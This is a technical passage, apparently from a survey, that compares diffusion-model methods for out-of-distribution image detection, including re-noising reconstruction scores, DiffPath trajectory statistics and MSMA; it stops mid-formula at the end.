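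The test gives evidence about class only in a narrow band of noise levels around the threshold, which is near 0.92 for the ImageNet model of Sclocchi and colleagues, because nearly every photograph keeps its class well below the threshold and loses it well above. An image that keeps its class at unusually high noise belongs to, or resembles, a class that the model readily generates. This supports the claim that the model can generate a lighthouse, for example, but it is not evidence that the model would generate the particular lighthouse in the image.

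## Scoring the return against a reference set

Suppose an image returns from partial re-noising with a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.02. Nobody can say whether that is large without knowing how other images fare at the same noise level. The one-pixel Gaussian model shows how much this matters. For any given noised value, the original sample and its randomly denoised version are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is

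$$\frac{2 s^2 b^2}{a^2 s^2 + b^2}.$$

For $s^2 = 0.25$, the usual error is 0.019 at a noise variance of 0.01 and 0.40 at a noise variance of 0.5. For a prior with less variation, $s^2 = 0.01$, it is 0.020 at a noise variance of 0.5. An error of 0.02 is therefore normal for a varied pixel under light noise or a nearly constant pixel under heavy noise, but is a twentieth of the usual error for a varied pixel under heavy noise. Similarly, in real images, plain sky should usually return with a small pixel error and gravel with a large one, whether or not the model would generate either picture.

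The errors also depend on the model's training data. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) scored satellite photographs of Louisiana with a model trained on Louisiana and with one trained on Germany. The German model gave larger errors for both ordinary and unusual images. It still ranked the images about as well as the Louisiana model did, but a cut-off chosen for the Louisiana model would have been wrong for the German one.

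The remedy is to run the same test on a reference set and express each error relative to the errors found there. For noise level $t$ and metric $m$, let $e_{t,m}(x)$ be the error of image $x$, and let $\mu_{t,m}$ and $\sigma_{t,m}$ be the mean and standard deviation of that error over the reference images. The z-score is

$$z_{t,m}(x) = \frac{e_{t,m}(x) - \mu_{t,m}}{\sigma_{t,m}} .$$

A z-score of 2 means the image returned two standard deviations worse than the average reference image. Because the scores use the same scale at every noise level, we can average them without the errors at high noise dominating the average. In the Gaussian model with $s^2 = 0.25$, a value ten standard deviations from the mean has an expected z-score of 1.4 at a noise variance of 0.01 and 28 at 0.5, so it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary value under light noise but easy under heavy noise.

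The average of an image's z-scores usually has a standard deviation below 1. How far below depends on how correlated the scores are, and an image that returns badly at one noise level tends to return badly at the next. If 200 z-scores all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.55 over the reference images, so an average of 1.1 is two standard deviations above the mean. It is safer to compute the same average for additional reference images and see where the test image ranks among them. The model should not have trained on any of the reference images, since it may reconstruct its training images unusually well, which would make other images look abnormal.

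### The founding detector

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a detector in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. Earlier detectors often used an autoencoder trained on normal images, hoping it would reconstruct other images badly. This works only if the compressed code is the right size, because an autoencoder reconstructs everything badly if the code is too small and everything well if it is too large. With partial re-noising, the user controls how much information gets through by choosing the noise level, so one trained model can cover the whole range.

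Their procedure reconstructs each image once from each of 100 evenly spaced noise levels. It compares every reconstruction with the original by MSE and by LPIPS, converts the 200 results to z-scores using a validation set, and averages them. The many levels replace repeated draws at each level. A fast sampler reduces the number of network evaluations per image from 50,500 to 5,050.

They trained a separate model on each of four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), CelebA (celebrity faces) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each model, the outsiders were images from other datasets and flipped copies of images like those it was trained on. This gave 15 pairs. The scores below are AUROC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

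| Model trained on | Other datasets | Flipped top to bottom | Mirrored left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST 97.4 | 88.6 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN 97.9, CelebA 68.5 | 63.2 | 50.5 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 99.0, SVHN 100 | 93.3 | 50.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 99.0, CelebA 99.6 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a notoriously hard pair because generative models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to give SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector based on likelihood scored 6.1 and a plain autoencoder scored 3.2, which means both almost always ranked a house number as more typical of CIFAR-10 than a CIFAR-10 photograph. The diffusion detector scored 97.9. It beat density-of-states estimation, the best earlier method that Graham and colleagues tested, on 13 of the 15 dataset pairs.

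It did much worse at detecting CelebA faces when the model had trained on CIFAR-10, scoring 68.5, below the plain autoencoder's 75.3. When the model had trained on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, it scored 99.0. A likely reason is that a model trained on varied photographs learns enough about edges, skin and shading to restore a face, but one trained only on faces learns little about objects such as lorries. How well the test separates two datasets therefore depends on which one the model trained on.

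The score of 50.5 for mirrored CIFAR-10 images is a failure on the benchmark, but it may be the correct result for a test of representation. A photograph of a car facing left is about as plausible as one facing right, and a good model should generate both. The scores for other flips fit this explanation fairly well. Faces are almost symmetrical from left to right but not from top to bottom, and they score 50.3 when flipped left to right and 93.3 when flipped top to bottom. Several digits, such as 0, 3 and 8, look much the same when flipped top to bottom, which may be why SVHN scores only 58.2 for that flip.

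The SVHN model's example reconstructions show that the signal comes from house numbers withstanding more noise than out-of-distribution images. House numbers still resembled the originals after noising to step 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Out-of-distribution images began to look different after step 100 and bore almost no resemblance to the originals by step 400. Beyond about step 700, the outputs looked more like fresh samples than reconstructions. On the paper's linear schedule, steps 100, 400, 500 and 600 correspond to noise variances of about 0.21, 0.87, 0.95 and 0.98. The house numbers therefore kept their resemblance until roughly the noise level at which small photographs change class, while the out-of-distribution images lost theirs well before it.

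No single range of noise levels suited every pair. When Graham and colleagues used only the lowest 200 steps, CIFAR-10 against SVHN still scored 90.8, but Fashion-MNIST against MNIST fell from 97.4 to 69.7. Dropping every level above step 400 raised the score for vertically flipped SVHN from 58.2 to 63.6, so for that pair the high levels had mostly added noise to the score. Using all the levels avoids having to choose a range without knowing what the outsiders look like. Covering the full range with 25 reconstructions instead of 100 lowered the scores by only 0.58 on average.

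On medical images, the detector scored at least 99.3 in every comparison, but the task was to separate six very different kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs. In *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023) tested a modified version on a harder task. They altered brain and abdominal scans in several ways, noised them only to step 200, and looked for regions that the model reconstructed poorly. The method caught blurred scans and scans with uneven brightness, but struggled with stretched anatomy, patches moved to the wrong place and slices replaced with black. They attribute these failures to a lack of anatomical awareness and suggest using models that work in three dimensions. The noise level probably contributed too, because light noise leaves large structures visible.

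### A replication that disagrees

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, re-ran this detector as a baseline for their own method, which measures the ODE path. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they report an AUROC of 0.390, compared with 0.979 in the original paper. A score of 0.390 is worse than chance, so the SVHN house numbers usually returned more accurately than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

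In the original paper, Graham and colleagues also tested each metric alone, and their results give a clue to what happened. On this pair, MSE scored 40.2 and LPIPS 98.5. On all six pairs that the two papers share, the re-run's results are fairly close to those for MSE alone.

| Trained on, against | Original, both metrics | Original, MSE only | Original, LPIPS only | Re-run by Heng and colleagues |
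|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 97.9 | 40.2 | 98.5 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 68.5 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 98.3 | 79.5 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 100 | 77.5 | 100 | 63.6 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 99.6 | 99.7 | 87.5 | 98.6 |

The re-run differs from the MSE column by 4.9 points on average, from the combined column by 20.4 and from the LPIPS column by 24.0. The simplest explanation is that the re-run used MSE alone, but neither paper explains the gap, and Heng and colleagues do not state which metric they used. Their short description of the method is evidence against this explanation, because it mentions perceptual quality and cites the LPIPS paper.

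A smaller budget can't explain the gap by itself. The re-run used 350 network evaluations per image, close to the 343 that the original method needs for seven reconstructions. With both metrics, seven reconstructions still scored 96.6 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But the budget could explain why all six re-run scores fall slightly or moderately below the MSE column, and differences in training could also contribute. Anyone with the trained models could settle this by scoring the same reconstructions with each metric.

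House numbers probably get low MSE because many of them are a few smooth strokes on a smooth background, with little fine detail to lose. Graham and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their autoencoders, which did badly whenever the out-of-distribution images had simpler textures than the training images. LPIPS is less prone to this on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it does no better than chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where MSE scores 70.3. Neither metric is reliable alone. Averaging the two gave the best or nearly the best result on every pair except CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where it came within two points of the best.

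### Resemblance to the reference set

A detector of this kind tests whether an image resembles the reference set under the chosen metric, which is a weaker claim than that the model represents the image. House numbers look more typical of CIFAR-10 by MSE than CIFAR-10 photographs do, yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to generate house numbers. A low score can simply mean that an image is easy to denoise.

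The reference set also determines what the score measures. Graham and colleagues used held-out images from the same dataset as the training images, which suits a detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. A claim about representation requires comparison with the model's own samples instead, generated with the same prompt and guidance scale. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. If a diffusion model of churches left people out, as the GAN of Bau and colleagues did, a photograph of a crowd outside a church might return as well as similar photographs but worse than the model's own samples.

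### One-step errors and velocity mismatch

Several later methods keep the comparison with normal images but change how they measure the error. The cheapest change is to skip the sampling. Le Bellier and Audebert add noise to the image, ask the network once for its guess $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image, and average the distance $d$ between guess and original over several noises:

$$e(x^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\, d\big(x^*,\, \hat{x}_0(a x^* + b\varepsilon)\big).$$

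An ideal network's guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noised one, so it gets blurrier as the noise increases. The method is most useful at low noise, where one network evaluation per draw is enough.

They trained models only on satellite images taken before floods in Germany and Louisiana, then tested them on three tasks: telling images taken before the flood from those taken after it, picking out images with visible flooding, and recognising images from the other region. The scores are again AUROC multiplied by 100.

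| Task | Germany, MSE | Germany, LPIPS | Louisiana, MSE | Louisiana, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the flood | 28.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 90.9 |
| Visible flooding | 68.5 | 60.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| Other region | 86.3 | 79.6 | 33.5 | 82.1 |

On the first task, MSE and LPIPS lead to opposite conclusions in both regions. By MSE, the model usually reconstructs images taken after the flood more accurately than the kind of image it was trained on, but by LPIPS it reconstructs them less accurately.

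A second score from the same study uses the probability-flow ODE instead of random noise to carry the image partway to noise and back, then measures the error. With LPIPS as the error measure, results on the first task rose to 87.9 for Germany and 94.5 for Louisiana. Solving the ODE exactly would return every image unchanged, so the error can come only from the numerical solver, which took at most 20 steps. The score therefore measures how hard the image's path is to follow in coarse steps. It did poorly at recognising the other region, with results between 41.2 and 68.3.

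A preliminary experiment with clouds shows why such scores need a simple baseline. A diffusion model trained on cloud-free images scored 85.1 at detecting cloudy ones, but average brightness alone scored 88.3. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the clear images, however, the diffusion score let through fewer of the cloudy ones (29.1%) than brightness did (41.6%).

*Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model that learns the velocity from noise to images along straight lines. The line from noise $\varepsilon$ to an image $x^*$ is $x_u = (1-u)\varepsilon + u x^*$, where $u$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the image). The true velocity along this line is $x^* - \varepsilon$, and the network predicts a velocity $v$. The method scores the squared difference between the two velocities at every pixel, so it can locate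 a defect as well as detect one.

They present this as an alternative to reconstruction, but one of their own results ties it closely to the one-step error. If $\hat{x}$ is the clean image implied by the predicted velocity, then

$$x^* - \hat{x} = (1-u)\,\big[(x^* - \varepsilon) - v\big].$$

The velocity mismatch is therefore the one-step error divided by $1-u$. The method also weights the squared mismatch by $u^2$, which gives the squared error of the network's noise estimate.

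For a network that has learned the normal images perfectly, Chen and colleagues show that the expected weighted mismatch is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even if the network had trained on the test images' own distribution, because some of the noise is impossible to tell apart from the image. The second is

$$(1-u)^2\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s_{\text{test}}(x_u) - s_{\text{normal}}(x_u) \big\|^2 ,$$

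where the two $s$ are the scores (gradients of log-density) of the noised test images and the noised normal images. The second term is zero when the test images come from the normal distribution, but the first usually isn't. Ordinary images thus have a mismatch too, and someone with a single image still needs normal images for comparison.

The main experiments test how well the method detects manufacturing defects. It draws 10 noises, evaluates the network at 10 points along each line and keeps the smallest mismatch among the noises at every pixel, so that a high mismatch from one noise can't cause a false alarm. On MVTec-AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of product and material, it scored 98.7 for detecting defective images and 97.7 for locating the defective pixels. On VisA, another industrial benchmark, it scored 98.0 and 97.5. The most informative comparison is with a reconstruction-based version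 using the same kind of network, which scored 96.6 and 96.5 on MVTec-AD, so the gain from velocity mismatch is modest. Comparisons with other established detectors are less controlled because those figures come from published results at other settings.

### Masking, subtraction and many metrics

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMD, which hides part of the image and has the diffusion model fill it in, instead of adding noise everywhere. Masking erases both fine and coarse features inside the hidden region but leaves the rest of the image intact. The test therefore depends on whether the model can predict the hidden part from the visible part.

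In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, LMD scored 99.2 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 55.7 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It averaged 86.5 over 12 pairs, against 74.6 for their re-run of the partial re-noising detector. If that re-run used MSE alone, the comparison is unfair to re-noising. On the six pairs in the table above, the original detector with both metrics averages 94.0, LMD 89.1, and the re-run 73.6. LMD also takes a lot of compute, about 10,000 network evaluations per image.

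*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that a complicated background can produce a large error even when the subject is normal. It noises and denoises the image $x$ to get $P(x)$, then repeats the process on the result, and subtracts the second error from the first:

$$d\big(x, P(x)\big) - d\big(P(x), P(P(x))\big).$$

If the first pass replaces an abnormal subject with a normal one and preserves the background, the background contributes about equally to both errors and cancels, so their difference reflects mainly the subject. The cancellation fails if the first pass also simplifies the background, because the second error will then be too small. To reduce the compute needed for repeated passes, the method uses a consistency model, which turns a noised image into a clean one in a single step. The second error provides a reference from the image itself,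 but telling a normal difference from an abnormal one still requires other images.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that any single score leaves some kinds of shift indistinguishable. Their method, DISC, therefore keeps the errors separate instead of averaging them. For each image, it builds a long list of numbers from several comparisons at each noise level, including MSE, LPIPS, SSIM (a measure of local structure), the stability of the network's internal features, and differences in texture and frequency content. To detect outsiders, DISC fits an isolation forest to the lists from normal images. This algorithm flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

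The extra metrics helped detection on CIFAR-10, where DISC averaged 82.6 over five kinds of outsider, while a version of the original detector that used only MSE averaged 75.3. A distance computed from a classifier's features scored higher, at 84.2. On ImageNet, DISC scored 74.0, compared with 65.3 for the best classifier-based detector.

The larger gain was in identifying the kind of shift, such as blacked-out pixels, mirrored images or pictures from another dataset. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind identified the kind correctly for 71.3% of CIFAR-10 test images using DISC's measurements, but for only 38.2% using MSE alone. Having many measurements explains much of this gain, since Jaziri and colleagues reached 70.8% by combining the scores of ten classifier-based detectors. On ImageNet, the same combination reached only 33.7% while DISC reached 62.0%, so there the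 re-noising measurements contained information that the other detectors lacked.

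## Measuring the rate of change and bending of the ODE path

Trajectory statistics are computed by following the probability-flow ODE from the image to noise, recording the network's noise prediction at each step, and reducing these predictions to one or a few numbers. Unlike partial re-noising, which tests an image by its reconstruction, they involve no denoising. The approach assumes that images from different distributions take measurably different paths. The best-known such method is DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues introduced in the paper where they also re-ran the re-noising detector. It needs only about ten network evaluations per image.

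### Length, speed and bending

With $y = x/a$ (the noised image rescaled to undo its shrinking) and $\sigma = b/a$, the ODE is $dy/d\sigma = \varepsilon_\theta$. If we treat $\sigma$ as time, the noise prediction $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the velocity of the path, and its size $\|\varepsilon_\theta\|$ is the speed.

Papers use words like "energy" and "curvature" for several quantities computed from this velocity, and these can disagree about the same path. Arc length is the total distance travelled, $\int \|\varepsilon_\theta\|\,d\sigma$. Summed squared speed, $\int \|\varepsilon_\theta\|^2\,d\sigma$, is often called energy and gives extra weight to the fast stretches. Geometric curvature is how sharply the path turns per unit of distance,

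$$\kappa = \frac{\big\|(d\varepsilon_\theta/d\sigma)_\perp\big\|}{\|\varepsilon_\theta\|^2},$$

where $\perp$ marks the part at right angles to the direction of travel. It is zero everywhere on a straight line. What DiffPath calls curvature is the whole change in the noise prediction along the path, with no sideways part singled out. That is acceleration, and a car speeding up on a straight road has plenty of acceleration but no curvature.

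Arc length and geometric curvature do not depend on how we measure time, just as a road's length and bends do not depend on how fast one drives along it. The other two quantities do depend on how we measure time, so replacing $\sigma$ with the step number changes both. Scaling affects all four. For example, doubling every pixel value and noise level doubles the arc length and halves the geometric curvature.

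The shrinking factor $a$ matters even more. The toy example in the DiffPath paper has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 in every direction around a mean image $m$. If we leave the shrinking in, the exact path is $x_t = x_0 - (1 - a_t)\,m$, so every image travels the same distance, about $\|m\|$, however atypical it is. If we undo the shrinking, the same path has length $\|x_0 - m\|\,(\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\max}^2} - 1)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest noise level. This length depends on the image only through its distance from the mean.

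### A path we can solve exactly

Now let the prior be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and add noise up to $\sigma_{\max}$ without shrinking the image. The exact noise prediction is $\sigma y/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and solving the ODE gives

$$y(\sigma) = x_0\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/s^2}, \qquad \text{length} = \|x_0\|\left(\sqrt{1 + \sigma_{\max}^2/s^2} - 1\right).$$

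The path is a straight line away from the mean. With $s = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 10$, its length is 19.0 times the image's distance from the mean. The table gives all four quantities for an image at distance $r$.

| Quantity | Value | Depends on how we measure time |
|---|---|---|
| Arc length | $19.0\,r$ | no |
| Summed squared speed | $37.0\,r^2$ | yes |
| Geometric curvature | 0 | no |
| Change in the noise prediction | $4r$ at the clean image, about $0.0005\,r$ at the end | yes |

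The curvature is always zero, and each of the other quantities measures only the distance from the mean. DiffPath's "curvature" is far from zero on this path, even though the path is straight.

A detector has to check for abnormally short paths as well as abnormally long ones, because samples from this prior nearly all lie at about the same distance from the mean, $s\sqrt{d}$ for images with $d$ pixel values. For a 32 × 32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and the distance varies by only about 1.3% between samples. A plain grey image at the mean has a path of length zero and a higher density than any other image, yet the model would essentially never produce it.

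The path bends when the prior varies more in some directions than in others. For example, if the standard deviations in two directions are 1 and 0.1, the path of an image one standard deviation from the mean in each direction turns through about 39 degrees as the noise grows. The path of a second image, ten standard deviations from the mean in the narrow direction and one in the other, turns through only about 5 degrees. The model would almost never generate the second image, yet its path is straighter, so heavy bending is not a general sign that an image is unfamiliar.

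### How DiffPath works

To run DiffPath on a test image:

1. Take a diffusion model that generates images without a prompt. It need not have trained on the dataset of interest.
2. Collect a reference set of images that count as normal.
3. Run DDIM inversion on every reference image, usually in 10 steps, and keep the noise predictions.
4. Reduce each image's predictions to a statistic, and fit a probability density to the reference statistics.
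5. Compute the same statistic for the test image. Its score is the fitted density at that value, and a low density marks the image as OOD.

The fitted density handles the problem of short and long paths, since a value can be unusual in either direction.

The simpler statistic, DiffPath-1D, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \left\|\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},\, t+\Delta t) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t)}{\Delta t}\right\|^2}.$$

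Heng and colleagues describe this statistic as the time derivative of the prediction, without the terms for the movement of the image. But their formula takes the difference between predictions at two successive points on the path, where both the image and the noise level differ, so it approximates the full acceleration.

DiffPath-6D uses six numbers. Three are sums, over all pixels and steps, of the noise prediction's entries, their squares and their cubes. The other three are the same sums for the change in the prediction. The odd powers keep the sign, which the 1D version loses. When the out-of-distribution images were CIFAR-10 images with the sign of every pixel flipped (on a scale from −1 to 1), the 1D version scored an AUROC of 0.500 and the 6D version 0.994. In the Gaussian example above, an image and its negative have mirror-image paths, so every measure of length, speed or bending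 is the same for both. This is a concrete example of the blind spots that Jaziri and colleagues proved any single score has.

The 1D version uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each reference value and averages the curves. The 6D version uses a mixture of Gaussians. The number of Gaussians and their shape came from a sweep over several settings, and the paper does not say how the final settings were chosen. If the choice depended on the outsiders' scores, the results are somewhat optimistic.

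DiffPath's sums count each step equally, however far the path moves during it. On the cosine noise schedule that Heng and colleagues used, about half of ten equally spaced steps fall below $\sigma = 1$. In the Gaussian example the path has covered only 6.5% of its length when $\sigma$ reaches 1, so the statistic depends much more on low noise than arc length does. This is probably an advantage, because at high noise the prediction is close to the starting noise that inversion recovers, whose size is roughly the same for most images. But counting steps equally also makes the statistic depend on the schedule and the number of steps, so the reference images and the test image must use the same ones.

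### What the theorem supports

The case for DiffPath rests partly on a theorem about two distributions $P$ and $Q$, each with its own exact noise prediction, $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\int_0^T \frac{g(t)^2}{b_t^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\big\|\varepsilon_P(x,t) - \varepsilon_Q(x,t)\big\|^2 dt \;+\; D(P_T\,\|\,Q_T),$$

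where $g(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters and the last term is nearly zero because both distributions end as pure noise. (The printed version divides by $b_t$, but the steps of the proof give $b_t^2$.) The more $P$ and $Q$ differ, the more their noise predictions must differ somewhere along the way.

Heng and colleagues therefore expect the size of the noise prediction to separate the two distributions. This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns the difference between two models' predictions at the same point, averaged over all images from $P$. DiffPath measures the size of one model's prediction, and it has to work on a single image.

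The last gap alone is enough to invalidate the argument. Let $P$ and $Q$ be Gaussians of variance 1 with means $m$ and $-m$. Their KL divergence is $2\|m\|^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. But by symmetry, the sizes of the noise predictions have exactly the same distribution for $P$ and $Q$, whether each has its own exact model or both share one centred between them.

A similar argument fails for the one-step reconstruction error. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) splits that error much as Chen and colleagues split the velocity mismatch, and shows that outsiders that are easy enough to denoise can have a lower average error than normal images.

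Heng and colleagues also give an empirical reason for using a single model. Their ImageNet and face models mapped images from unfamiliar datasets to roughly Gaussian noise, although a trace of the original picture sometimes remained. This shows that the inversion works on such images, as it did for galaxies in the dog model that Zhu and colleagues studied. Evidence that the resulting path statistics measure how unfamiliar an image is has to come from the detection results instead.

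### The reference set decides what counts as normal

Over 12 pairs of datasets, DiffPath-6D averaged an AUROC of 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA faces and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure comes from resizing both datasets in the same way, because blur from enlarging only one would have revealed which dataset an image came from. The CelebA model was not trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but with CIFAR-10 as the reference set it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.910.

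With SVHN as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the outsiders, the same face model scored 0.939. The network is the same in both tests, so each image has the same path. House numbers went from abnormal to normal only because the reference set changed. A model trained only on faces should generate neither house numbers nor lorries. A normal DiffPath score therefore means that the image's path resembles those of the reference images, not that the model represents the image. The network is used to measure the paths and could have been trained on almost any images.

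Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this reading in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*. They define OOD relative to the reference images used in the evaluation, and do not assume that a diffusion model reliably indicates what belongs to its own training distribution.

As with re-noising, a test of representation would need the model's own samples as the reference set. None of the studies in this section uses them. With that reference set, an abnormal path would be some evidence that the model does not generate the image. A normal path would be weaker evidence that it does, because many different images can share the same six numbers.

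Training does matter, though. With random, untrained weights, DiffPath-6D averaged 0.501, which Heng and colleagues call consistent with guessing. But the individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.693, and guessing would not normally produce scores that far from 0.5 on test sets of this kind. Even random weights respond to some differences between datasets, often in the wrong direction, and the scores above and below 0.5 happen to average out.

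The results also show how much training on the reference data helps. The table gives DiffPath-6D's AUROC for each reference set, averaged over the four outside datasets.

| Model trained on | Reference: CIFAR-10 | Reference: SVHN | Reference: CelebA | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.853 | 0.838 |
| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
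| ImageNet | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
| Untrained | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

When SVHN or CelebA was the reference set, the model trained on it scored best, by a large margin for CelebA, so the statistic depends somewhat on what the model has learned. But when CIFAR-10 was the reference set, the CelebA model beat the CIFAR-10 model. Nearly all of that lead comes from the test where the outsiders were CelebA faces, in which the CelebA model scored 0.897 and the other three trained models scored between 0.482 and 0.502. Training on the outsiders can therefore help as much as training on the reference set, which makes little sense if the score measures how well the model represents an image.

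*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trained diffusion models on its own scientific data and then ran DiffPath on them. On one task, the AUROC was 0.973 for the 1D version and 0.993 for the 6D version. The paper reports no run with a model trained on other data, so these results show that inlier training can work well but not how much it contributes. The original DiffPath fits its density to the training split. *KLIP* (2026), which uses DiffPath as a baseline, instead fits the density to normal images held out from training, a precaution that a re-noising test also needs.

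### Similar categories and step counts

DiffPath is poor at separating datasets that differ mainly in subject. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs much like those of CIFAR-10, but from a hundred other categories. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, DiffPath scored 0.590 on this pair using the face model and only 0.604 using the model trained on CIFAR-10. If the test measured representation, the CIFAR-10 model should do much better, since it has no obvious reason to generate the other hundred categories.

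On a standard benchmark for such fine distinctions, DiffPath-6D with the ImageNet model scored 0.607 with CIFAR-10 as the reference, against 0.907 for a nearest-neighbour method based on a classifier. With TinyImageNet as the reference, DiffPath-6D scored 0.845, the highest of five methods. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so in that task the model had trained on images like those in the reference set.

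The 6D version is better on average, scoring 0.850 with the ImageNet model, compared with 0.806 for the 1D version. But the 1D version did better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it scored 0.965 and the 6D version scored 0.856. Adding more statistics helps detect some cases that a single statistic misses, but it can also weaken a strong signal.

The effect of the number of inversion steps is harder to explain. With the face model, the average AUROC was 0.929 at 5 steps, 0.931 at 10, 0.919 at 25 and 0.910 at 50, and the AUROC for single pairs changed much more. If the useful signal were a property of the exact path, using more steps should measure it more accurately and raise the AUROC.

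| Steps | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | SVHN against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.996 |

Heng and colleagues leave this for future work. Part of the signal may be the solver's error. A coarse solver deviates from the exact path by an amount that depends on the image, and the ODE-based score of Le Bellier and Audebert appeared to detect this deviation in satellite photographs. The uneven weighting of noise levels may also contribute. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the statistic as a geometric property of the image's path.

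### Scores without a path

An older method, multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA), does about as well as DiffPath without following any path. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) introduced it in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They give the network the clean image and set its noise-level input to each of ten values in turn, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{10}$, ranging from 0.01 to 1. At each level they record the size of the estimated score, multiplied by the noise level. They then fit a density or nearest-neighbour model to the lists of ten values from normal images and use it to flag unusual ones.

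One noise level isn't enough. For example, a distribution on a line might have most of its mass near 10 and a small separate bump near 50. At low noise, the score is almost zero at the top of the small bump, just as it is at the main peak, because the density is flat at both. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 blurs the two bumps together, and the score at 50 then points strongly toward the main one. But this much noise also makes points just outside the main peak look normal. In experiments on photographs, a single high level did badly, three levels were too few, and using more than ten made little difference.

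With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, MSMA detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.991, depending on the model fitted to the lists. A test on brain scans is harder because the scans differ less from the reference set, taken from children aged 9 to 11, as the children tested get older. MSMA's score fell from 0.999 for one-year-olds to 0.997 for two-year-olds, 0.961 for four-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds. A follow-up, *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), applies the method to patches to find where in an image the anomaly lies.

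Heng and colleagues re-ran MSMA on their 12 pairs, where it averaged 0.945, slightly above DiffPath's best of 0.931. Both methods used ten network evaluations. MSMA evaluates the clean image at every level instead of moving along the path, and it keeps the levels separate instead of adding them up, so Heng and colleagues' description of it as a special case of DiffPath that uses only the first-order statistic isn't quite right. In the Gaussian example, the size MSMA records at each level is $\sigma\|x_0\|/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, which is again the distance from the mean multiplied by a constant.

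MSMA had an advantage in this comparison because it trains a new model on each reference set, whereas DiffPath used one model throughout. We therefore can't tell from the two results how much the path itself adds. A fair comparison would apply both statistics to the same network. Rouzoumka and colleagues propose a protocol with this kind of control, which gives all methods the same model, matches noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio and counts network evaluations. Using it, they find that the network's internal activations, recorded in a single evaluation at low noise, already contain much of the useful signal.

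Other methods also avoid computing the ODE path. *DOSE3* (2025) computes the first three of DiffPath's six sums for sequences of vehicle positions and orientations, but adds random noise to its inputs instead of inverting them. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) likewise fits a density to a score from a single model. In the simplest case, computing this score takes one model evaluation and one derivative.

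### Medical images

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, adapted DiffPath to medical images and cut the inversion to five steps. Their score is

$$\Big\|\sum_t \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\|^3 + \Big\|\sum_t \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_t}{\Delta t}\Big\|^3,$$

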